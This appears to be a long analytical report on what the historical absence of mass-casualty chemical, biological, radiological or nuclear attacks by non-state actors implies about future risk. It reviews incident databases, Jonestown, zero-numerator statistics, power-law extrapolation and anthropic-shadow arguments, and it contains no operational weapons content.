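# What the historical absence of mass-casualty attacks can and cannot tell us about future risk

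## What exactly has not happened?

Unconventional weapons are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, often called CBRN weapons. States built the large arsenals, but cults, insurgent groups and individuals have also sought such weapons, and some have used them. Followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh poisoned restaurant customers in Oregon in 1984. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. In the autumn of 2001, weeks after al-Qaeda hijackers killed about 3,000 people in the United States, letters containing anthrax killed five more. The fear that terrorists would next kill thousands with such a weapon shaped American policy for years and helped lead to the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

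Researchers know of no terrorist group or lone attacker who has killed as many as 1,000 people with an unconventional weapon. Peter Bergen, a national security analyst, reviewed the quarter century since 2001 in *CTC Sentinel* (2026), a journal published at the US military academy at West Point. He found that terrorists had made and used chemical weapons in that time but had killed few people with them.

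Analysts have long drawn opposite lessons from this. *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus 1998), a history of the illicit use of biological agents, described one camp that thought it was only a matter of time before a terrorist caused mass casualties with a biological agent, and another that saw no grounds for concern in the empirical record. Carus thought neither view helpful, because planning for any imaginable catastrophe leads to demands that no government can meet, and dismissing the danger had led American intelligence officials to overlook Aum Shinrikyo entirely.

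### The definition

A *mass-casualty attack* here means a deliberate attack by a non-state actor who uses an unconventional weapon and kills at least 1,000 people. No such attack has happened, but if almost any part of that definition were removed, it would include attacks that have.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 would qualify if the definition left out the word "unconventional". Ackerman and Pate, in *Assessing the Threat of Mass-Casualty Bioterrorism*, stressed how little technology those attacks needed, since the hijackers returned to a decades-old tactic. They were therefore willing to kill thousands of strangers, and were able to do so without chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

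Without "non-state", the list of qualifying cases is long. Johnston (2017), who compiles a public list of chemical and biological attacks, gives 90,000 deaths from gas in the First World War, 5,000 at Halabja, where the Iraqi military attacked Kurdish civilians in 1988, and 1,429 in the suburbs of Damascus in August 2013. Without "deliberate", the accident at Bhopal in 1984 counts as well: a leak from a pesticide plant killed 3,787 people by Johnston's figure. Toxic chemicals plainly can kill thousands of people in a city, so the thing to explain is why no non-state attacker has done it on purpose. (Johnston's list is one person's compilation, and some entries are shaky. The 6,504 deaths that it assigns to chemical attacks in Laos, for instance, rest on allegations that scientists have disputed for decades. The cases above are much better documented.)

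The Damascus case also shows how much the record can depend on who is identified as the attacker. Johnston attributes the August attack to the Syrian military, as most governments and investigators did, but notes that the Syrian government accused the rebels of a series of smaller attacks that spring. If the evidence had pointed to a rebel group in August, the record of non-state attacks would include one with mass casualties, and this report would have to address a different question.

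The word "casualty" ordinarily covers the injured as well as the dead. If injuries count, non-state attackers have caused more than 1,000 casualties several times. Johnston lists 5,511 people injured in Tokyo, 2,283 when a Jewish group poisoned SS prisoners near Nuremberg in 1946, and 1,500 near Mosul in 2016, when Islamic State fighters set a sulfur mine on fire. Ackerman and Pate put the Tokyo injured at "over 1,000" and still wrote that Aum Shinrikyo had failed to carry out a mass-casualty attack, so they too must have had deaths in mind. Deaths are the better measure for comparing cases, because injury counts mix people with lasting damage and people who had symptoms for a few hours. But a threshold based on deaths understates the harm the Tokyo attack did to its survivors.

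The figure of 1,000 is a convention, and lowering it to 500 or even 100 would change little for attacks on outsiders. Apart from deaths inside cults and bombs that killed mostly by blast, the deadliest non-state attack that Johnston lists as a single event killed 19 people, at a police post in the Philippines in 1987. The best-known cases killed a similar number of people or fewer.

| Case | Year | Actor | Deaths |
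|---|---|---|---|
| Rajneeshee poisonings, Oregon | 1984 | Followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh | 0 |
| Tokyo subway | 1995 | Aum Shinrikyo | 13 or 14 |
| Anthrax letters, United States | 2001 | Bruce Ivins, a government scientist, according to the FBI | 5 |
| Chlorine bombings, Iraq | 2006–07 | Al-Qaeda in Iraq | 115, mostly from the explosions |

Counts of the deaths in Tokyo differ. Older lists, including Johnston's, give 12, Bergen gives 13, and counts of 14 include a victim who died in 2020 of injuries from the attack. The Iraqi figure of 115 covers all deaths at the scene of 15 separate bombings, and it is the largest in the table only because the explosions killed people. Charles Faddis, who led the CIA's operations against the network behind the bombings, told Bergen that people were dying in the blasts and that nobody was dying from the chlorine. Counting only deaths from the chemical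 would bring the figure close to zero.

### How researchers count incidents

Behind the famous cases stand several hundred obscure ones, and the size of that number depends heavily on what a compiler lets in.

Carus searched open sources for every case in the twentieth century in which somebody used, acquired or threatened to use a biological agent, and investigated more than 270 allegations. Only 54 of them concerned terrorists, and Carus could confirm 27 of those, about a tenth of the total. Another 82 were criminal cases, 56 of them confirmed. In 113 more, it was unclear whether the perpetrator was a criminal or a terrorist. Carus confirmed 97 of these, almost all of them anthrax hoaxes. In many cases, therefore, "confirmed" means that somebody made a threat, whether or not they had any anthrax.

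Carus defined bioterrorism as the threat or use of a biological agent for a political, religious, ecological or other ideological cause. Official American definitions of terrorism also require an intention to intimidate a government or a population. Carus dropped that requirement because it would exclude groups for whom mass killing is the goal itself, as well as attackers who hope the outbreak will be mistaken for a natural one. This definition is clearly better for studying mass-casualty attacks, because a group that wants to kill as many people as possible may have no demands to make of a government. Carus later concluded in *The History of Biological Weapons Use* (2015) that some supposed uses had never taken place and that the evidence for others was poor.

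The most widely used database of non-state cases, *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors* (POICN), covers all four kinds of weapon. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, built it. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced it to remedy the lack of a comprehensive collection that would allow statistical work. POICN includes only ideologically motivated cases, but it covers failed attempts, plots and "proto-plots" (plans at an early stage) as well as completed attacks. It contained 517 events, of which only 224 were uses of a weapon, according to *Breaking taboos*, a study of insurgents' use of these weapons.

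START has since extended the collection. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder 2025) reported 593 events between 1990 and 2024, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. The agent is known to have killed someone in 65 of the 284, or 23 percent. Known deaths from agent effects over the 35 years total 546, little more than half the thousand that a single mass-casualty attack would require. Public information does not establish how many people died in 28 of the attacks, so the true total is probably higher, though it is hard to believe that any one of them killed a thousand people. More than four fifths of the attacks involved chemical agents, and 28 involved biological agents.

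Counting events can also mislead. The database has a spike in 1998 because the Chinese government reported 22 events that year and attributed them all to one group. Chinese authorities reported only two other events in 35 years. Those 22 events together count 22 times as much in the yearly totals as Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway, which is a single event.

Because of START's rule about ideology, its main database leaves out purely criminal attacks, including four of the five toxin attacks on American presidents since 2012. Binder describes a separate, still experimental database of such cases, with 71 events and at least 64 deaths, mostly from 2014 to 2023. START also keeps a file on individual perpetrators that goes back to 1932. It includes twelve people who, acting alone, each killed five or more, 203 people in all. All twelve were criminals without an ideological cause, so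 a count of terrorist attacks will miss the lone actors who have killed the most people.

Other compilers use different criteria. *2000 WMD Terrorism Chronology* (Pate, Ackerman and McCloud, 2001) included criminal cases, hoaxes and pranks, nearly all of which POICN would exclude, even though Gary Ackerman worked on both. Researchers can also get different totals from the same database. The Global Terrorism Database, which START also maintains, covers terrorism of every kind since 1970. Tin, Pepper and colleagues counted 347 chemical attacks in it from 1970 to 2018, after discarding ambiguous events. *Five Decades of Global Chemical Terror Attacks* counted 383 over a period one year shorter.

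The compilers' death tolls, at least, are similar. *Terrorism-Related Chemical, Biological, Radiation, and Nuclear Attacks*, which draws on the same database, counts 930 deaths from all unconventional terrorist attacks from 1970 to 2018. Chemical attacks account for 921 and biological attacks for nine. Radiological attacks killed nobody, and there were no nuclear attacks. START's newer collection, a different database that starts twenty years later, also puts total deaths below 1,000.

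### Jonestown

The deaths at Jonestown, Guyana, on 18 November 1978 could have doubled that total. Members of the People's Temple, an American religious movement that had settled there, died of poison on the orders of their leader, Jim Jones. Johnston includes the deaths in the list of chemical and biological attacks, names the cult as the attacker, and gives 913 killed, 276 of them children. In the broader *Database of terrorist attacks and related events*, Johnston codes the day's events as "criminal", describes them as mass suicide and murder, and gives 918 killed. The difference of five matches the number of people, including a US congressman, whom the cult's gunmen shot dead at a nearby airstrip.

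Jonestown is a debatable case of a non-state attack with a chemical weapon. The killing was deliberate, and a group with an ideology organised it and used poison. Small children cannot commit suicide in any meaningful sense, so for them at least the word "murder" is right. But the victims belonged to the group, many adults seem to have gone along with it, and nobody had to get a weapon past anyone's defences. The last point matters most for estimating future risk, because governments fear attacks on people who do not cooperate, and Jonestown is poor evidence about how hard those are to carry out.

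Compilers have treated such cases inconsistently. The deadliest chemical attack counted by Tin and colleagues killed 200 people, so their data cannot include Jonestown, even though it falls within their study period. But that attack, in Uganda in 2000, was also a cult's killing of its own followers, and it accounts for more than a fifth of all the deaths in their study. Their total would have been 721 if they had excluded both events and more than 1,800 if they had included both.

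Jonestown falls just short of the 1,000-death threshold. But it disproves a looser claim, sometimes made, that no private group has ever killed hundreds of people with poison. That claim is defensible only if it is limited to victims outside the group.

### Motive, capability and base rate

Nearly every argument about this record uses the terms *motive* and *capability*. Motive is a wish to kill on this scale that is strong enough to act on. Anger at a government or a boast about owning terrible weapons is not enough. Capability is the knowledge, skill, materials, money and organisation needed to carry out the wish. An attack requires the same person or group to have both at once, so we cannot tell from the absence of attacks which was missing. Abandoned plots present the same problem. START knows of 32 cases in which plotters gave up on an unconventional weapon. In at least 12 of them, the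 same people went on to plan a conventional attack, so they had not lost the will to do violence. The count does not show whether they found the unconventional weapon too difficult or merely less attractive than a bomb.

A *base rate* is how often a kind of event has happened per year, or per person or group who might cause it. It is the usual starting point for a forecast, and it depends on every choice described above. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) estimates the base rate of biological attacks using 24 biocrimes from 1990 to 2015 and 42 bioterrorism incidents from 1972 to 2014. Each set comes to about one a year. Other estimates cited in the paper range from 0.35 to 3.5 a year. Only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents, the anthrax letters, killed anyone.

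The same four decades give a base rate of about one a year for bioterrorism incidents, about one in forty years for incidents that kill, and zero for mass-casualty attacks. Millett and Snyder-Beattie settled on one incident a year with up to tens of deaths, which is a fair summary of the small events. There are no mass-casualty attacks to summarise in the same way. One can estimate their rate from the small events, by assuming that attacks that kill ten people and attacks that kill ten thousand are the same kind of event, or from the zero itself. Either estimate depends heavily on an assumption.

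The historical absence of mass-casualty attacks is compatible with three different states of the world. In one, the risk is low because very few people want to kill in this way, the task is extremely hard, and both facts are stable enough that the coming decades should look like the past ones.

Another interpretation is that the risk has been substantial all along and the world has been lucky. An event with a two percent chance of happening each year has about a 36 percent chance of not happening in fifty years, so a long period without an attack would not be very surprising even if the risk were real. A darker version of this interpretation adds that the worst catastrophes leave no one to record them, so anyone alive to look back should expect to see a history without one.

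Particular conditions may instead have kept the risk down: a shortage of skilled people with the motive, the difficulty of the work, and the vigilance of police and intelligence services. Carus leaned this way, having found abundant evidence of people who wished to cause mass casualties but lacked the capability. Bergen reads the years since 2001 the same way and asks whether the barriers will hold as artificial intelligence and synthetic biology spread. If they do not, the absence of mass-casualty attacks in past decades is much weaker evidence about future risk.

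## How much can years without an attack say about the yearly risk?

Doctors face the same difficulty when a surgeon has never lost a patient, or when a new drug has caused no serious reactions so far. Dividing zero events by the number of trials gives a risk of zero, which is too low because the event could still happen. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses how to estimate the risk in such cases.

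Statisticians can improve on zero, but only by adding assumptions. The usual one is the *constant-rate assumption*: the chance of a mass-casualty attack is the same every year, in the future as in the period observed. The simplest formulas also treat years as independent, so that what happens in one year does not alter the chance in the next. (They take for granted, too, that somebody would be around to record an attack, which is safe for an attack that kills thousands and less so for one that kills everybody.)

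If the yearly chance of an attack is p, the chance of a year without one is 1 − p, and the chance of n such years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose, for illustration, that the record has 50 years without an attack.

| Yearly chance of an attack | Chance of 50 quiet years | Chance of an attack in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 1% |
| 1% | 61% | 10% |
| 2% | 36% | 18% |
| 5% | 8% | 40% |
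| 10% | 0.5% | 65% |

Fifty years without an attack is strong evidence against a yearly risk of 10 percent, which would almost certainly have produced an attack by now. It is much weaker evidence for distinguishing between low risks. Fifty such years are only about 1.6 times as likely if the yearly risk is 0.1 percent as they are if it is 1 percent. But the chance of an attack in the next decade is about ten times as high at 1 percent, and a government might reasonably plan quite differently for the two risks.

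### A bound and two estimates

The rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in 1983, gives an upper limit of about 3/n on the yearly probability of an attack after n years without one. By convention, the limit is the probability p at which a record with no attacks would occur one time in twenty. For 50 years, solving (1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05 gives 5.8 percent, and the rule gives 3/50, or 6 percent. The rule works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for any n above 30.

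A yearly chance of 5.8 percent implies a 45 percent chance of at least one attack in the next ten years. The 45 percent applies only if the true yearly rate is the highest the record allows, and every lower rate fits the record better. Quoted alone, it could be mistaken for a forecast.

A forecast requires a prior, or a judgement about how plausible each possible rate was before the record began. In the 18th century, Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow, given that it has always risen before. He started by treating every value of the unknown chance, from 0 to 100 percent, as equally plausible. This gives Laplace's rule of succession: after n trials without the event, the chance that it happens on the next trial is 1/(n + 2), as if the observer had started with two imaginary trials and the event had happened in one of them.

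After 50 quiet years the rule gives 1/52, or 1.9 percent, for the coming year. Each further quiet year would lower the estimate, so the figure for a decade is less than ten times that. The chance that the first year is quiet is 51/52. If it is, the chance for the second is 52/53, and so on up to 60/61 for the tenth. Multiplied together, these fractions cancel to 51/61, the chance that all ten years are quiet. The chance of an attack within the decade is therefore 10/61, or about 16 percent.

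Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician, proposed a different starting point in the 1940s. He wanted a prior that would give the same answer whether people expressed the unknown chance as a probability, as odds, or on some other scale. For an event that either happens or does not, the Jeffreys prior puts extra weight on chances near 0 and near 100 percent. This is equivalent to starting with one imaginary trial instead of two and counting it as half an attack. The estimated chance of an attack is then 0.5/51, or about 1 percent, for the coming year and about 9 percent for the decade.

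All three calculations use the same 50 years and assume a constant rate. The 45 percent figure is higher than the 16 percent figure mainly because it uses an upper bound on the rate, while the 16 percent figure averages over all the rates that remain plausible, most of which are well below that bound. The choice of prior explains little of this difference, since Laplace's prior gives a 95 percent upper bound of 5.7 percent a year, almost the same as the rule of three. The difference between 16 and 9 percent is due entirely to the choice of prior.

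Winkler and colleagues think this second difference undermines any claim to objectivity. Analysts use such priors, which they call "noninformative", to keep their own opinions out of the result. The choice among them hardly matters with plenty of data, but it matters a great deal with zero events, because an analyst can bring the estimated risk as close to zero as they like by shifting the prior's weight towards the two extremes. After only ten trials with no events, these priors give upper bounds from almost nothing to 24 percent.

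Both priors are also odd descriptions of what anyone believes. Each puts half its weight on yearly chances above 50 percent. Someone who held either would have thought a mass-casualty attack as likely as not in the first year of the record, and surely few people have ever thought that.

They propose building existing knowledge into the prior. In their main example, radiologists have given a new contrast agent to 167 patients without a serious reaction, and the agent it replaces harms 0.15 percent of patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. Because the old agent is a good guide to the new one, the prior can be centred on its record, which gives an estimated risk to the next patient of 0.022 percent and an upper bound of 0.11 percent. Mass-casualty attacks have no comparable predecessor with a known risk, which is a large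 part of why estimates of their risk differ so much.

Using the upper bound to be cautious can make a danger look less likely, as a case in the family of Smith, one of the three statisticians, shows. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she was ill depended on how often the test gave false alarms, and it had not yet given one. The rule of three sets a high limit on the false-alarm rate, and a higher rate makes any single positive result less worrying. With that limit as the rate, the baby had a 1.8 percent chance of having the disorder, whereas the best estimate of the rate gave 5.3 percent, almost three times as much.

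The same thing could happen with attacks. Suppose one occurred next year and investigators wanted to know whether attacks had become more likely. If they took 6 percent as the old yearly rate, the attack would look like bad luck, whereas at 1 percent they would have more reason to suspect a change. Multiplying bounds together causes a different problem. As *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out, the result is more pessimistic than the 5 percent level that the rule of three is meant to have. An analyst who multiplies the highest plausible number of willing groups by their highest plausible chance of success gets a worst case much less likely than either figure alone.

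### Which years to count, and whether to count years

The results depend heavily on when the count begins. The table gives the chance of an attack in the next ten years after attack-free periods of three different lengths.

| Length of the quiet record | At the 95% upper bound | Laplace's rule | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 70% | 28% | 15% |
| 50 years | 45% | 16% | 9% |
| 100 years | 26% | 9% | 5% |

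There is a case for each length. Twenty-five years is roughly the time since the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters. Fifty years is close to the period that the Global Terrorism Database covers. A hundred years goes back to the decade after the First World War, when people already knew that poison gas could kill on a large scale. But a longer record is better evidence only if somebody could have carried out such an attack in the earlier years. After a thousand years without an attack, Laplace's rule would give a chance of about 1 percent for the next decade, but that low figure would rest mostly on centuries when nobody had the means.

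The choice of period is a problem even when the count is well above zero. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* counts 18 cases in which states used, or may have used, biological weapons over the 85 years from 1915 to 2000, which gives about a 20 percent chance per year. The paper halves this to 10 percent because most of the cases preceded the treaty that bans these weapons and many fell in great-power wars, which are infrequent. This adjustment seems sensible, but it rests on judgement.

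If the rate has varied, the rule of three limits only its average over the period. Forty years of no risk followed by ten years at 26 percent a year would have the same one-in-twenty chance of producing no attacks as 50 years at 5.8 percent. So the older years provide little evidence against the view that the danger has grown recently, for instance because of new technology.

It may be better to count attempts than years, because the number of people and groups who try to carry out attacks can change. START's database has 284 attacks and attempted attacks in 35 years, none of which killed 1,000 people. If each of these was a trial, Laplace's rule gives about a 0.35 percent chance that the next one will kill 1,000 people. If attempts continue at about eight a year, the chance for the next decade is 22 percent. Counting the 35 years as trials also gives 22 percent, and the two methods will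 agree as long as the number of attempts per year stays the same.

It makes a large difference when that number changes, or when most of the attempts were never real trials. Many of the 284 were small attacks on particular people, by attackers who may not have intended to kill thousands. Suppose that only ten groups in the past half-century seriously tried to do so, and all failed. Laplace's rule then gives the next group about an 8 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one group succeeds in the coming decade is 15 percent if two more try and 65 percent if twenty do. The past record is the same in both cases, and the formulas do not give the number of groups.

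### Can smaller attacks fill the gap?

We have very little data on large attacks because none have occurred, but there have been many small ones. If the sizes of attacks follow a regular pattern, researchers can use the small attacks to estimate how often to expect a large one, just as seismologists use small earthquakes to estimate the frequency of large ones.

Researchers have found that terrorism has a *heavy tail*, meaning that rare, very large events account for much of the total harm. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) explains the idea with city sizes. The 600 largest cities in the United States had an average population of about 166,000 in the 2000 census. If their sizes followed a bell curve, the largest would have been about as big as Indianapolis, with 782,000 people, but New York had eight million. If human heights were distributed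 like city sizes, nearly 60,000 Americans would be as tall as the tallest man ever recorded, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

Deaths in terrorist attacks roughly follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in the death toll divides the frequency of attacks at least that deadly by the same factor. For terrorist attacks of all kinds that kill at least ten people, the factor is about 25. Attacks that kill at least 1,000 people are therefore about 25 times rarer than those that kill at least 100, which are about 25 times rarer than those that kill at least ten.

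Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used this regularity to assess how surprising the September 11 attacks were. They removed the attack on New York from a record of 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007, then asked whether the remaining attacks would have led anyone to expect one of that size. The New York attack killed 2,749 people in their data, almost six times as many as the next largest, a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007.

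A simplified version of their calculation starts with the 994 attacks that killed at least ten people. Under the power law, each had about a 1 in 2,600 chance of killing 2,749 people or more. The expected number of attacks that large is therefore 0.38, and the probability of at least one is 32 percent.

Their full method allows for two further kinds of uncertainty. They drew 10,000 random samples from the data, each as large as the original and with repeats allowed, and fitted a curve to each to see how much the answer depends on a few large attacks. They also tried two other curves, the log-normal and the stretched exponential, which fall away faster than a power law at extreme sizes. They could not tell from the data which of the three was right. The power law gave a probability of 30 or 35 percent for the 40 years, depending on how they chose the point where the tail begins. The stretched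 exponential gave 19 percent and the log-normal 11 percent. Their headline range of 11 to 35 percent reflects differences between models and doesn't include the uncertainty within each one. The 90 percent interval for the 35 percent estimate runs from 18 to 67 percent.

They also repeated the exercise using only attacks from before 1998, most of them international, and got 48 percent. This is their best evidence that we can learn about large attacks from small ones, since those records ended before the event in question. But they chose the method knowing what had happened, so the result is not quite a forecast.

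The three models' forecasts for 2012 to 2021 depended far more on the number of attacks expected each year than on the passage of time. At about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, the level of 2007, the models gave a 19 to 46 percent chance of another attack as large as the one on New York during the decade. At 400 a year they gave 4 to 12 percent, and at 10,000 a year 64 to 94 percent.

These figures cover every kind of weapon, and bombs account for most of the risk. In an appendix, Clauset and Woodard split the attacks by weapon. For chemical and biological weapons alone, the probability of an attack that kills at least 2,749 people was 2.3 percent over the whole 40 years, with a 90 percent interval from 0 to 8.5 percent. That is about 0.6 percent per decade. Lowering the threshold to 1,000 deaths might multiply that by two to four, if the exponents in this literature are roughly right, but it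 would still be far below the 16 percent from Laplace's rule. Using data on small attacks as an informative prior therefore gives a much lower estimate, though it is harder to say whether these are the right small attacks to extrapolate from.

### From small biological attacks to extinction

Millett and Snyder-Beattie extrapolated much further, to roughly estimate the risk that a biological attack would end humanity. One of their three models, which they called "naive", was a power law with an exponent taken from earlier work on chemical and biological terrorism. In that work, multiplying the casualties by ten makes an attack only about three times rarer, compared with 25 times for deaths from terrorism in general. An attack with more than 1,000 casualties is therefore about 30 times rarer than an attack with one.

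One estimate assumes a single attack each year, so an attack with more than 1,000 casualties should come about once in 30 years. Extending the same line gives about 14 attacks in a million that would kill more than five billion people. The estimate supposes that a tenth of those would lead to extinction, which makes the yearly risk of extinction 1.4 in a million.

The exponent is the weakest part of this estimate. It comes from Clauset and colleagues, who fitted it to only 19 chemical and biological attacks and warned that so few cases made the fit weak. They measured an attack's size by the number of people injured or killed. They counted 5,012 casualties for Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway, a number they described as "erroneously high", and about 200 for the other 18 attacks combined. Correcting the Tokyo figure alone would barely change the exponent, because the method works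 with logarithms. But most of the casualties survived, so the curve may not describe deaths. Counting only deaths could change the exponent a good deal, since the Tokyo figure would drop from 5,012 to 13 or 14.

Even if one accepts the data, the error in the estimated frequency grows with the size of the attack. Clauset and colleagues gave an exponent of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.2. Moving the exponent from one standard error below this value to one above changes the estimated frequency of attacks with 1,000 casualties by a factor of about 16. For attacks with five billion casualties, a million times more than the largest event in the data, the factor is more than 7,000.

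The assumption of one attack a year matters just as much. As Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge, their incidents include hoaxes, threats and attacks that hurt nobody, while the power law describes only attacks with at least one casualty. If we start from the rate of deadly attacks, about one in 40 years, and keep the same exponent, an attack with 1,000 deaths comes once in roughly 1,300 years instead of once in 30. Counting only deadly attacks therefore lowers the yearly risk from about 3 percent to less than 0.1 percent.

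In the blog post *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023), a philosopher who doubts high estimates of biological risk, finds little credible support for these numbers and thinks that power-law estimates in this field face "substantial difficulties". He seems right about the power law. Millett and Snyder-Beattie asked readers to treat their results as rough orders of magnitude that rest partly on guesswork. They also argued that uncertainty should not reassure anyone, because the truth has much more room to lie above an extremely low estimate than below it. That is a fair reason not to treat 1.4 in a million as a ceiling, but it doesn't show how much higher the truth might be, and it would apply equally to any very small number, even an invented one.

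### One distribution or several?

All these extrapolations assume that large and small attacks belong to the same distribution. Clauset and colleagues defended this assumption for terrorism in general. They argued that large attacks need no separate explanation because there is no statistical break between them and small ones, even though September 11 may have been a very different operation from a roadside bombing.

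Their own figures make this hard to apply to unconventional weapons. When they separated attacks by weapon, each type had its own exponent. A tenfold increase in casualties makes a bombing about 33 times rarer and a chemical or biological attack three times rarer. According to *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009), the power law still holds when researchers divide attacks by weapon or by the target country's wealth, but not when they divide them by region or tactic. The overall curve therefore combines different kinds of attack and may not describe any one of them well.

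Biological attacks may well differ from bombings. A bomb's death toll depends on its power and on how many people are nearby, but a contagious disease can spread far beyond the people the attacker exposed, so the worst biological attack could be far worse than any bombing. On the other hand, killing thousands may require skills that poisoning a few people does not. Attacks might then be common up to some size and almost absent beyond it, and a curve fitted to the small attacks would overstate the danger. Nineteen attacks are too few to distinguish these possibilities.

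Statisticians who discussed Clauset and Woodard's paper raised related doubts about terrorism as a whole. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, an introduction to that discussion in *The Annals of Applied Statistics*, mentions questions about how best to model rare and extreme events and whether terrorist attacks are independent draws from one distribution. One reply, *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), also raises the problem of predicting rare events from previous history alone. Clauset and Woodard had already conceded much of this. They wrote that it would be "foolish" to believe in such independence in any strong sense, though they thought it a workable approximation for the whole world over several decades. They added that their data already reflect the work of police and intelligence services, because prevented attacks are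 not included. Their estimates therefore hold only for a future with similar prevention.

The essayist and former options trader Nassim Taleb objects more generally to drawing comfort from a record without extremes. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb (2020) argues that one enormous event proves such events are possible, but a long run of ordinary events does not prove they are impossible, because a heavy-tailed process also produces ordinary events most of the time. He gives the example of an engineer who designs a levee to withstand the worst flood on record. That flood was itself worse than any previously recorded, so an engineer who used the same method before that flood would have built the levee too low.

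The average size of past events is misleading for the same reason. In *What You See and What You Don't See*, Taleb (2020) calculates how much of a power law's true average comes from events larger than any in the sample. With the exponent that Clauset and Woodard found for terrorism in general, that share is typically about an eighth for a sample of 994 attacks and nearly two fifths for a sample of 19. With an exponent as low as the one for chemical and biological casualties, the average is infinite unless something, such as the size of the world's population, limits the number of casualties.

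Taleb's argument shows that the record cannot rule out a mass-casualty attack. It does not show that one is likely, and it applies equally to many disasters that will never happen. But one attack should change the estimate of yearly risk much more than another decade without one. Under Laplace's rule, ten more quiet years after the first 50 would lower the estimate for the following year only from 1.9 to 1.6 percent, while a single attack next year would roughly double it, to 3.8 percent.

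He does allow that someone who understands the process very well may be able to rule out extremes without having seen any. For mass-casualty attacks, that would mean knowing who has wanted to carry one out and what stopped them.

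## Does it matter that we could not have observed our own extinction?

The calculations so far exclude events that would leave nobody to record them. No history could include such an event, so some researchers have concluded that a long, safe past is a poor guide to how dangerous the world is.

*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) makes this argument about disasters on a cosmic scale. Some people had feared that a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, in New York State, might destroy the Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom warned against taking reassurance from the nearly four billion years that life has lasted, which might seem to show that natural events that destroy planets are extremely rare. If something sterilised the average region of space every 10,000 years, almost every planet would be dead, but anyone alive to ask the question would still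 be on one of the few that had escaped.

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) used the title phrase to name the past catastrophes that nobody could observe because they would have left no observers. Scientists estimate the risk from asteroid impacts, supervolcano eruptions and exploding stars partly from how often they have happened before. Ćirković and colleagues argued that such estimates are systematically too low for any event that could wipe out its observers, and that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to end humanity.

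### The volcano model

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007) applies the argument to a supervolcanic eruption like that of Toba, in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. The argument needs only two numbers, the chance P of an eruption in a given period and the chance Q that observers survive an eruption if one occurs.

| What happens in the period | Probability | Is anyone left to look back? |
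|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 1 − P | Yes |
| An eruption that observers survive | PQ | Yes |
| An eruption that kills all observers | P(1 − Q) | No |

People can look back only on histories without a fatal eruption. If an eruption occurs in a given period with probability P, and observers survive it with probability Q, they get through the period with probability 1 − P + PQ, of which PQ comes from eruptions they survived. Survivors should therefore expect to find an eruption in a fraction PQ/(1 − P + PQ) of past periods. If eruptions can be fatal (Q < 1), this fraction is less than P for any P between 0 and 1.

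Ćirković set the probability of an eruption, P, at 0.5 and the probability of surviving one, Q, at 0.1. Of 1,000 inhabited planets, 500 would then have no eruption over a given period and 500 would have one, which the inhabitants of 50 would survive. Of the 550 planets still inhabited, 50, or 1 in 11, would have an eruption in their past. The true chance was 1 in 2, so survivors who estimated it from the frequency in their own history would get a figure too low by a factor of 5.5. The factor is larger for deadlier eruptions and grows without limit as Q approaches zero.

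### Survival is also evidence

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), Teruji Thomas, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, accepts this arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. Thomas points out that the formula starts from a known chance of eruption and gives the frequency that survivors should expect to find, whereas anyone estimating a risk has to infer the unknown chance from the observed frequency.

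He replies that life's long survival is itself evidence that potentially fatal events are rare. He agrees with Ćirković and colleagues that, once we take that survival as given, the observed frequency points to a higher true rate. But he argues that these two effects cancel exactly, so the observed frequency is a sound guide to the true rate.

A numerical example shows the cancellation. Suppose that nine in ten eruptions are fatal, that the chance of an eruption per period is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 11, and that a planet's inhabitants look back over 11 periods and find one eruption. They were about 280 times as likely to survive this long if the chance is 1 in 11. Given that they survived, they were 3.9 times as likely to find exactly one eruption if the chance is 1 in 2. Dividing 280 by 3.9 shows that the whole history is evidence for 1 in 11 over 1 in 2 by a factor of about 72. One head in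 11 tosses of a coin, where survival plays no part, would be evidence for a 1 in 11 chance of heads over 1 in 2 by the same factor.

The deadliness of eruptions does not affect the estimate of how likely they are, because the chance that observers survived all k eruptions is Q^k, whatever the value of P. So once the inhabitants have counted the eruptions, they learn nothing more about P from the fact that none was fatal. Thomas compares this to a man who tosses a coin to find out whether it is biased, while his dog sometimes barks at heads. If the dog never barks, the man learns nothing about the coin that he didn't already know from counting heads.

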